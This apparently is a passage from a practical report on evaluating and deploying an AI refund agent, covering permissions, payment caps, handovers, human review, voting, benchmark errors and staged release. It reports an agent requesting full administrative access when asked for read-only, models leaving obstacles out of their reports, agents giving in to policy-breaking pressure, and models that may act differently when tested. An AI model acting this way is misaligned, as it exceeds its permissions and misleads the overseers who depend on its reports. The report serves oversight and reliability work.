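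Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems, instead of assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most refunds take a clerk a few minutes, which is in the range where human time is the poorest guide to difficulty, at least in METR's software tasks.

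Ruiqi Zhao proves that METR's curves are always compatible with a failure risk that rises during each task. Weibull values below 1 therefore do not show that an agent becomes safer the further it gets. In the earlier example of an agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks, about 80% of the tasks still free of error after 70 steps are the easy ones. The average error rate has fallen from 1% per step to 0.4%, although no individual task has become any safer.

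Zhao found no evidence that risk falls as a task goes on in METR's repeated runs, which contain more information. For five leading models in the older data, the results are evidence against a steady or falling risk. That conclusion assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one, an assumption that was false in the arithmetic experiments. An agent's good performance so far is not a good reason for a retailer to relax its checks late in a long case.

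### What a horizon tells an organisation about its own task

Suppose a supplier tells the retailer that its agent uses a model with a 40-hour horizon, and a typical refund takes a clerk 6 minutes. For 2,000 requests a day, the logistic curve predicts about 15 failures with GPT-5's steepness, which is within the limit of 20, but about 55 with Opus 4.6's. The retailer therefore can't tell from the horizon alone whether the agent meets even the ordinary limit.

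For severe failures, the calculation gives an absurd result. With GPT-5's steepness, the curve predicts 1 failure in 100,000 for tasks that take a human about a tenth of a second. METR's scores also do not distinguish failures that are easy to fix from those that are not.

All of this assumes that refunds resemble METR's tasks, but they differ in several ways. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, whereas an experienced clerk who takes 6 minutes may be relying on knowledge that the agent lacks. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

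Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference can be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google on real work with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, as Faisal reports. The METR-based estimates were roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had to infer those estimates from the models' scores on other tests, so the ratios are rough, but they are far larger than any correction in the statistical reanalyses. The Thinkingbox result for GPT-6 Astra, the model with the week-long horizon, also suggests a large difference. The model completed only 58% of the test's business tasks on a single attempt, although few of them look like more than an hour's work for trained staff.

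A long or fast-growing horizon is still a good reason to test an agent, or to retest one that failed a year ago. If the work is technical and takes people much longer than the 50% horizon, the agent will probably fail more often than it succeeds.

The retailer can also apply METR's method to its own work, since its records probably show how long clerks spent on past requests. It could group those requests by handling time and run the agent on a sample from each group. If the agent gets 99.5% of the short cases right but only 93% of those that took clerks more than 20 minutes, the retailer has a reason to send long cases to staff. The handling time of a new request isn't known when it arrives, so the rule for choosing which cases to send would have to use something visible at the start, such as the number of orders involved or an earlier complaint on the account.

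## Catching and containing the failures that remain

Suppose tests show that the refund agent gets 100 of a day's 2,000 requests wrong, five times the limit for ordinary failures. The retailer may still be able to use it, because errors harm customers only when the surrounding software and staff fail to catch them. The retailer should therefore judge the model, software limits and staff together.

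A system of people and software can fail even when no single part seems to be at fault. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose search tool finds an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair. Separate tests of the tool, the model and the technician might all have gone well.

### Limits that the agent cannot override

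An agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to delete customer records or change bank details. Removing a permission is safer than telling the agent not to use it, since a model can misapply an instruction.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. A separate automatic check blocked the action. Pan and colleagues recommend such a check for every action with outside effects. They also suggest describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's but restricting its access like that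 of "an untrusted service account".

Restricting an agent has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in an isolated environment as safe but laborious, because staff must configure each new capability. Lorica's *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (2026) cites Lyft's warning that a tightly scripted agent can't handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't prescribe every step the agent takes. A retailer could similarly limit which payments its agent may make but let it decide what to look up.

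Before taking a necessary action that can't be undone, the software can wait for a person to confirm it. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model waits for the user's input on consequential decisions, but this depends on the model recognising which decisions are consequential. Ordinary code can hold every payment above $500, whether or not the model recognises the payment as consequential.

Confirmation works best when it is requested rarely. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but many users have stopped looking at them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections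 must be matters of taste, but people seem to look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. Requiring confirmation only for refunds above $500, for example, would give a supervisor 20 to confirm each day if there are 2,000 refunds a day and 1% exceed that amount.

Coding agents have already deleted companies' live data. A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too, so the backup needs separate credentials, and staff should practise restoring from it. With hourly backups, the retailer would lose at most an hour's records, or about 83 requests. A backup can't recover money that has been paid out, but if the retailer holds large refunds overnight, staff can cancel a mistaken one in the morning.

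Payment caps limit the cost of the failures that still occur. If the agent can pay no more than $500 without approval, it can't send $5,000 to a stranger in one payment. It could still send ten payments of $500, so the software also needs to cap the total paid out on each order at no more than the customer paid.

An hourly cap on refunds limits the loss from an error that the agent repeats on every request. Suppose the agent normally pays out about $2,500 an hour, then misreads a new policy and doubles every refund. Without a cap, it would overpay by $60,000 in a day. If the software stops all payments once they reach $4,000 in an hour and alerts staff, the overpayments reach about $2,000 before someone investigates. But a busy hour after a holiday could also trigger the stop.

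These limits work mainly against severe failures. A wrongful denial of a $40 refund breaks none of them, so the retailer needs another way to find most of the 100 daily errors.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

In a handover, the AI system passes a case to a person. The refund agent could attach a confidence score to each decision, and the software could send the cases with the lowest scores to clerks. This works to the extent that wrong decisions get lower scores than correct ones.

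Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent is right on 90% of the cases it marks as 90% certain. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that marks every case as 95% certain, and is right on 95% of them, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the retailer can't use its scores to choose which cases to hand over. An agent that gives 70% to every correct decision and 60% to every wrong one has poor calibration, but the retailer can use its scores to identify every error.

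Suppose the refund agent hands over the 400 cases it is least confident about each day. Reviewers decide them from scratch and get 2% wrong, slightly more than the clerks' usual 1.5% because these cases are harder.

| | Confidence separates cases well | Confidence carries no information |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors among the 400 cases handed over | 85 | 20 |
| Agent's errors among the other 1,600 | 15 | 80 |
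| Reviewers' errors on the 400 | 8 | 8 |
| Errors that reach customers | **23** | **88** |

With good discrimination, the arrangement makes 23 errors a day. The agent alone would make 100 and the clerks alone about 30, but 23 is still above the limit of 20. At six minutes a case, the handovers take 40 hours of staff time a day, compared with 200 hours if clerks handled everything.

Handing over more cases could make the result worse. A handover reduces errors only if the agent is more likely than the reviewer to get the case wrong, and the agent gets just 0.9% of the remaining 1,600 wrong. If the retailer handed over another 100 of these at random and reviewers again got 2% wrong, total errors would rise to about 24. If it instead handed over the 100 least confident cases and six of them were agent errors, the total would fall to 19, just inside the limit.

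Calibration matters when the retailer sets a threshold in advance. The retailer might hand over every case scored below 98%, where the agent's chance of error exceeds the reviewers' 2%. That works only if decisions scored 98% are right 98% of the time. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct with test results. If those decisions prove right only 93% of the time, the retailer can treat a score of 98% as 93%. This correction doesn't help if right and wrong decisions receive the same scores.

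The retailer can measure discrimination by running the agent on past requests, ranking the results by confidence and counting the errors in the lowest fifth. One day's requests would be too few for a precise estimate. If 85 of 100 errors fall in that group, the true share could be from about 77% to 91%, so between 17 and 31 errors a day would remain.

Severe failures may be harder to catch this way. If they occur on 1 request in 10,000 and the handover catches 85% of them, it still misses 1.5 per 100,000 requests, which is above the limit even if reviewers make no mistakes. An agent that has misread a policy may also assign high confidence to every decision based on that mistake.

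### How well people catch an AI system's errors

The calculation assumes that reviewers decide each case themselves. It is quicker to show them the agent's answer and ask whether it is right, but in recent experiments people who checked AI output this way missed many errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded. Those who often delegated work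 to AI agents did no better than others.

Specialists have similar trouble. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. If the retailer's reviewers saw the agent's answers and caught 44% of the 85 errors handed to them, about 48 would get through. Including the 15 errors the agent never handed over, 63 would reach customers instead of 23.

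People can miss an AI system's errors and still benefit from using it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right on their own kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. Citations raised the adoption of correct advice from 34% to 77%, but cut resistance to incorrect advice from 92% to 35%. Similarly, clerks could become more willing to accept a refund agent's decisions, right or wrong, if it quotes a policy clause with each one, even when it quotes the wrong clause.

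*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate is higher if we count only cases in which an expert who was right received wrong advice.

Better displays have been of limited help to people checking AI agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking an agent that operates a computer. When shown a full list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

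### Why vigilance falls as errors become rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are uncommon, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who expects nearly every case to be fine needs stronger evidence before calling one wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items.

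The refund agent's severe failures are far rarer than that, at perhaps two a day among 2,000 proposals. Handover helps by concentrating the errors reviewers see. About 21% of the 400 least confident cases are wrong, compared with 5% of all requests, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert.

Checking less can also be sensible when the error rate falls. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets a task in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours. Full checking is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). When the researchers gave an AI reviewer these figures and the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not exactly as their theory predicted.

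The same arithmetic applies to refunds. Suppose a full check costs $1 of a clerk's time and always catches the error. If an ordinary failure costs $15, checking every proposal is worthwhile only when more than 1 in 15 is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the retailer would spend $100 on checks to save $15. If a failure costs $5,000, checking is worthwhile when more than 1 in 5,000 is wrong. A clerk may therefore be right to check small refunds only briefly, as long as large ones get a full check.

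People also review requests less carefully once approving them becomes a habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also sells the automatic check that the study compared with human review.

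A visible failure seems to restore people's attention only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for this.

The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain some of the gain. The retailer could copy this by adding proposals it knows are wrong to the clerks' queue and telling the clerks afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure how often the clerks catch wrong proposals. Software would have to block the planted payments.

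### What agents leave out of their reports

A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary will miss any problems the summary leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests these models, released in November 2026, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that they otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended. A company that upgraded could therefore get less complete reports even though most of these tests showed little change. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

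The refund agent's obstacle might be a courier's database that doesn't respond. The agent denies a lost-parcel claim and reports, "Claim reviewed, not eligible." A clerk would probably assume the courier had confirmed delivery. Nothing in the report is false, so checking each statement would not reveal the problem.

The scaffold can record what happened independently of the agent's account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that they need to supervise the work while it is under way. But nobody can watch every step of 2,000 requests a day, and people overlook errors in long lists of steps. A short list compiled by the software from the tool records would be more practical. It could show the clerk every failed lookup, every required check the agent skipped and every change to the customer's account.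 A denial that followed a failed courier lookup could go to a clerk automatically, however confident the agent was.

### Doing the work more than once

The remaining measure is to have more than one system do or check the work. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

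Several checkers can find more errors than one if they miss different things. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. The study did not count false alarms, so it doesn't show whether pooling the reviewers' findings saves work overall. If ten reviewers each raised many false alarms and a person had to investigate every flag, that could take more work than the reviewers saved.

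Another approach is to have several agents decide the same case and let software, called the voter, adopt the majority's answer. Suppose three refund agents each fail on 5% of requests. If their failures are independent, at least two of them fail on only 0.7% of requests, or about 15 of the 2,000 daily requests, which is within the ordinary limit.

In practice, all three agents may fail together because they use the same ambiguous policy document, the same faulty order record or models with similar training data. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, the vote fails on about 22 requests a day, which is over the limit. If half do, it fails on about 54. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail at once.

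Voting also works only if the voters are usually right. In the study of rare targets, combining several people's judgements generally reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses when individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three people each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses about 65%.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting among three models in a system that extracts a substance's official hazard statements from European Chemicals Agency web pages. The system kept each statement that a majority of the available models reported. They used saved pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and ran each page ten times through each model. Server errors reduced the 270 calls to 267 valid ones. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the statements in the official record.

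| | Failures on 2 substances with one hazard statement | Failures on 7 substances with several | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of real requests concern substances with several statements. They allow for different prior beliefs but not for random error from a small sample.

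Voting protected the system from the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, and corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. But it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which made no errors. A team that can identify its best model in advance might do as well by using it alone. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a voting system with the best single model rather than the average one.

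The vote's only failure came from the rule for combining answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree on each statement. Qwen left one out, and the voter dropped it, although GPT-5-mini had reported it correctly. The voter is a single point of failure, because every answer passes through it. If it fails with probability v, and at least two agents fail together with probability d, the system fails with probability:

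v + (1 − v)d

The system can't fail less often than the voter, however good the agents are. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter that failed on 5% of requests would largely erase the system's advantage over Gemini, the middle model. If the refund agents' voter sent money to the wrong account once in 10,000 requests, those errors alone would be ten times the limit on severe failures.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether Gemini's and Qwen's failures share causes. The two models never failed together, though they would be expected to do so on about three runs if their failures were independent. But all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three others, and there would be a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the substances each model failed on were random.

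For the same reason, the 267 calls amount to far fewer than 267 independent tests. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267, and the way failures clustered by substance suggests it is near the low end. When they counted substances instead of runs, the estimates for GPT-5-mini and the voting system overlapped too much to show which was better. By the clean-test formula, nine independent successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. The nine substances were also not a random sample, and the models may have learned the public classifications in training instead of reading them from the page.

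A system can also hand a case over to a person when its agents disagree, as Tunctürk and colleagues suggest but did not test. In their experiment, at least one model was wrong in 37 of the 90 sets of runs, so a person would have had to review 41% of the sets to prevent the vote's single failure. Qwen's 30 errors would have caused most of those reviews. Without Qwen, GPT-5-mini and Gemini would have disagreed only seven times, and GPT-5-mini was right each time.

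## Moving from test results to live use

A refund agent that stayed within its limits in testing may still exceed them in live use. Real customers behave differently from test ones, and the test may have scored some answers wrongly. The retailer can check for both problems first, then let the agent decide a few real cases at a time.

### Requests and customers that differ from the test

A test usually words each request in one way, but real customers word the same request differently, with one asking to cancel a subscription and another to end a plan. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect by running every task as written, then with the instructions reworded, and dividing the second success rate by the first. They do the same with changed data formats, such as reordered fields or different date styles, and with tool faults such as timeouts. If the refund agent gets 99% of requests right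 as written and its ratio for rewording is 0.95, it would get about 94% of reworded requests right, making 119 errors a day instead of 20.

The retailer should test rewording first, since most models in the Princeton study handled it worse than faults or changed formats. But the ratio compares averages, so it stays at 1 if rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed. The retailer should also count the requests whose result changed after rewording, and compare that with how many change when the same wording is run again.

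Simulated customers are often easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of cases. When general-purpose language models played the customer instead, the agent's success rate was higher with most of them, up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o in the same role. People also tended to give a name and wait for questions, while simulators often supplied the email address and order number at once.

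The agent therefore failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulator. If the same ratio applied to the refund agent, 20 errors a day in simulation would become about 33 in live use. The participants were playing a role, though, and some tasks were faulty, so the ratio is only a rough warning.

Simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 retail tasks by how often an agent using GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. It also did better with speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%). GPT-4o is an old model, but a test with one style of customer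 would miss such a gap in a newer agent too.

Real customers also press for exceptions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores.

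Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The retailer could ask staff from other departments to play customers, including some who argue, in a few hundred cases.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports errors in 24 of its 50 tasks. In some, the answer key requires the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. The highest accuracy on this leaderboard is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26 tasks.

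Deciding which tasks are faulty takes judgement. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 by hand, 20 of which were also on a list of 24 from researchers at Amazon. GPT-5, given the same job, flagged 35, but about a third of those were sound according to the manual check. Removing the 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so a few of the tasks removed may have been hard rather than faulty.

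Later versions of τ-bench have errors too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but failed the task because the answer key required the figure 1628.

The retailer can create the same problem by using its clerks' past decisions as the answer key. Clerks get 1.5% of requests wrong, so a perfect agent would appear to make 30 errors a day, which is over the limit. Reviewers need to settle each disagreement before anyone counts it as a failure.

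Leaked answers usually make scores too high. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, many of which require web browsing. In an audit that Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes, researchers found three ways their agent could reach GAIA's answers:

- The file for each task contained the correct answer, and the agent could open the folder that held it.
- The file paths of attachments contained the benchmark's name, which told the agent what to search for.
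- Websites hosted copies of the answers, and in many cases the agent went straight to one.

The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host copies. They also found faults that had lowered scores. For example, the agent had failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing.

The records in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) include a run in which an agent came across the answer to its task online and continued without using it. Someone has to read the full record of a run to tell whether the agent used an answer it found.

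When a retailer tests an AI system on past refund requests, the order records may already show the refunds that clerks issued, which could skew the results. The retailer should restore each record to its state when the request arrived.

Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that they will behave well in live use.

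### Releasing the agent in stages

A staged release begins in shadow mode, in which the agent receives every live request and records what it would do, but clerks still make the decisions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses in medicine, because it puts no patient at risk.

The silent run is the retailer's best chance to gather evidence about severe failures. The agent handles all 2,000 daily requests, and at the error rates assumed earlier it would disagree with the clerks on about 50 a day. Fifteen days without a severe failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the severe failure rate. That limit is still ten times the rate the retailer allows, and it leaves out any failure that both the agent and the clerk made.

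A silent run can also expose a fault that nobody thought to test. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent run of an automatic checker that looks for made-up content in a live agent's output. In its first run, the checker raised a false alarm about star ratings, which legitimately repeat. The alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed the rule at once, and the next 26 days passed without another. Those 26 days are still compatible with a false alarm on up to about 11% of days. Because the checker flagged nothing during that time, they also don't show that it would catch real errors in live use.

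A silent run cannot show how customers respond to the agent, because they are talking to the clerk. Measuring their response requires letting the agent decide some real cases. At 5% of traffic, it would decide 100 cases a day. In three days it could gather the 299 clean cases needed to support the ordinary limit, but the 299,572 needed for the severe limit would take about eight years.

Sending the agent a small share of traffic limits the damage. If it fails severely on 1 request in 1,000, it would cause two severe failures a day at full traffic, but only one every ten days at 5%.

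The retailer also has to choose which 5% of requests to include. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends starting with only low-risk tasks and later comparing the new system with the old one on randomly assigned tasks. Starting with simple returns would be safer, but success there would not show how well the system handles lost-parcel claims. The retailer could begin with simple returns for a few days, then draw the 5% at random from all requests.

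*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests trying a changed prompt on 5% to 10% of traffic and watching errors and customer feedback for 24 to 48 hours. That would catch an obvious breakdown, but two days at 5% gives the refund agent only 200 cases. Even if it handled all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be 1.5%.

A longer schedule might look like this:

| Stage | Requests the agent decides each day | Cases reviewers check |
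|---|---|---|
| Silent run | None, though it records a decision on all 2,000 | Every disagreement with a clerk |
| 5% of traffic | 100 | All |
| 25% of traffic | 500 | 1 in 5 |
| Full traffic | 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

Before the release starts, while nobody has a result to defend, the retailer should write down what will stop it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also requires someone to have explicit authority to stop the release. For the refund agent, the rule could be that one severe failure pauses the release until staff find the cause.

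Stopping means returning the work to the clerks or to an earlier version of the agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing this step before full release. Switching back does not recover money the agent has already paid out, so the plan also needs to cover how staff will correct the affected cases.

### A stopping rule for ordinary failures

Ordinary failures need a different rule, because even a good agent will have some. If the retailer stopped the release whenever 3 or more of a day's 100 cases failed, it would stop an agent with a 1% failure rate on about one day in 13.

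Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a tester check the results after every case without inflating the risk of error. Suppose the retailer wants to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one, with a 5% risk of error either way. The retailer tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be at 3% than at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each correct case multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.01, or 3.

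The two error risks set the limits for the ratio. The retailer stops the release if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and accepts the agent if the ratio falls to 1/19. It keeps testing while the ratio is between those limits.

| Failures so far | Accept at case number | Stop if they occur by case number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 254 | – |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |

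With no failures, the ratio falls below 1/19 at the 145th case, on the second day at 5% of traffic. Three failures multiply the ratio by 27, which is enough to stop the release if they occur within the first 20 cases. For an agent with a 1% failure rate, the test would need about 290 cases on average to reach a decision, compared with roughly 500 for a fixed-size test with the same error risks.

Passing the test does not prove that the agent's failure rate is below 1%. The test only compares 1% with 3%, and 145 clean cases are much more likely at 1%. They are also compatible with a rate of up to about 2%, which would mean 40 errors a day. An agent with a 2% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing the whole test. To claim a rate below 1%, the retailer still needs 299 clean cases or a longer test that allows some failures.

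The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, as does the international standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, published by BSI. But three failures in one morning may all come from the agent misreading the same clause about gift cards. Stopping would still be right, but the retailer should look for a shared cause before concluding that the agent performs poorly in general.

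### Finding failures that nobody reports

Once the agent is live, complaints reveal only some of its failures. To find more, the retailer can review a random sample of all finished cases, including those without an error message or a complaint.

In the schedule above, reviewers check every case at 5% of traffic, 1 in 5 at 25% and 1 in 20 at full traffic. That is 100 cases a day at every stage, or about ten hours' work at six minutes per case. Software should choose the cases, because staff might pick the interesting or easy ones.

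Suppose customers report six errors a day, well under the limit of 20. Over ten days, reviewers check 1,000 cases and find 30 errors. The failure rate is then about 3%, or 60 errors a day, with a 95% range of about 41 to 85. The agent is far over its limit, and customers are reporting only about a tenth of its errors.

Reviewers should decide each case without seeing what the agent did, since people who check a visible answer miss many errors. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they err as often as the clerks, they would produce 1.5 false disagreements a day, more than the one real error expected from an agent that just meets its limit. A second reviewer should therefore settle every disagreement.

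The retailer can feed the results into the sequential test and restart it after each acceptance. An agent with a steady failure rate of 1% would still trigger a false stop every two or three months. If its rate rose to 3%, the test would usually detect the change within two or three days.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that a sample can never rule out errors in the cases nobody checked. This matters most for severe failures. An agent exactly at the limit for severe failures would cause about seven a year, and an audit of 1 in 20 cases would find one roughly every three years. The retailer should check all the cases where severe failures are most likely, such as the 20 or so refunds above $500 each day. It has to leave those results out when it estimates the agent's overall failure rate from the random sample, or the estimate will be distorted.

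Changes in behaviour can give an earlier warning. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking how often an agent uses each tool. If the refund agent suddenly checks courier records half as often, there may be a problem, or fewer parcels may have gone missing.

### What to retest after a change

Evidence about the agent applies to the version that produced it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats each new version as a new candidate, which has to pass the tests and the limited release again. For small changes, the retailer can retest only the parts that the change could affect:

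| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The vendor's model | Every kind of request, with repeated runs; the confidence threshold for handovers; how often clerks catch the agent's errors; then a new silent run and a new 5% stage |
| The prompt or the policy text | Requests that the new wording concerns, plus a fixed sample of every other kind; then the 5% stage |
| A tool | Every kind of request that uses it, with normal replies, errors and timeouts; the payment limits too, if the tool moves money |

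The fixed sample matters because a prompt change can affect cases it wasn't meant to change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* found in its experiments that adding seemingly helpful instructions improved results on some kinds of task and worsened them on others. For example, telling the refund agent to be more careful with gift cards could make it refuse more lost-parcel claims.

A new model needs the most retesting, because it could change any decision. It can also change what the confidence scores mean, so a threshold that sent 85% of the old model's errors to clerks might send them far fewer of the new model's errors. Restrictions in ordinary code, such as a cap on payments, work the same way whichever model the agent uses. If the vendor releases a new model every few months, the retailer will never collect 150 days of clean traffic on one version, so its case for the severe limit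 has to rest largely on those restrictions.

The vendor may also change the model without saying so. Researchers at Princeton University recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to detect this. The retailer could run the same 100 requests every night and compare the results with earlier ones. A sequential test also suits this purpose. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates that a sequential test to check whether an agent still passes 90% of its tests or has dropped to 80% would need about 52 runs on average if the rate is still 90%, compared with 109 for a test of fixed size.

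### The written reliability case

A reliability case is a document that sets out what an organisation claims about a system and the evidence for it. Pan and colleagues advise writing one before giving a system more autonomy. With their headings, a short version for the refund agent might read as follows:

| Heading | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund requests, and pay up to $500 without approval |
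| Operating conditions | English-language requests, about 5% of them lost-parcel claims; named versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| Definition of failure | Ordinary and severe failures, with examples, and who judges doubtful cases |
| Measures | Failures of each class per request, with confidence bounds |
| Test evidence | Results by kind of request, the silent run and the 5% stage, with every failure listed |
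| Monitoring | Random audit of 1 case in 20; a check of every refund above $500; who can stop the agent |
| Limits and renewal | What the evidence does not cover, and which changes require new tests |

The measures have to include the number of requests as well as failures. Pan and colleagues show why with two years of California records of how often test cars left self-driving mode. Waymo reported 224 cases and Zoox 58, but Zoox's cars had driven far fewer miles, and its rate per mile was about seven times Waymo's.

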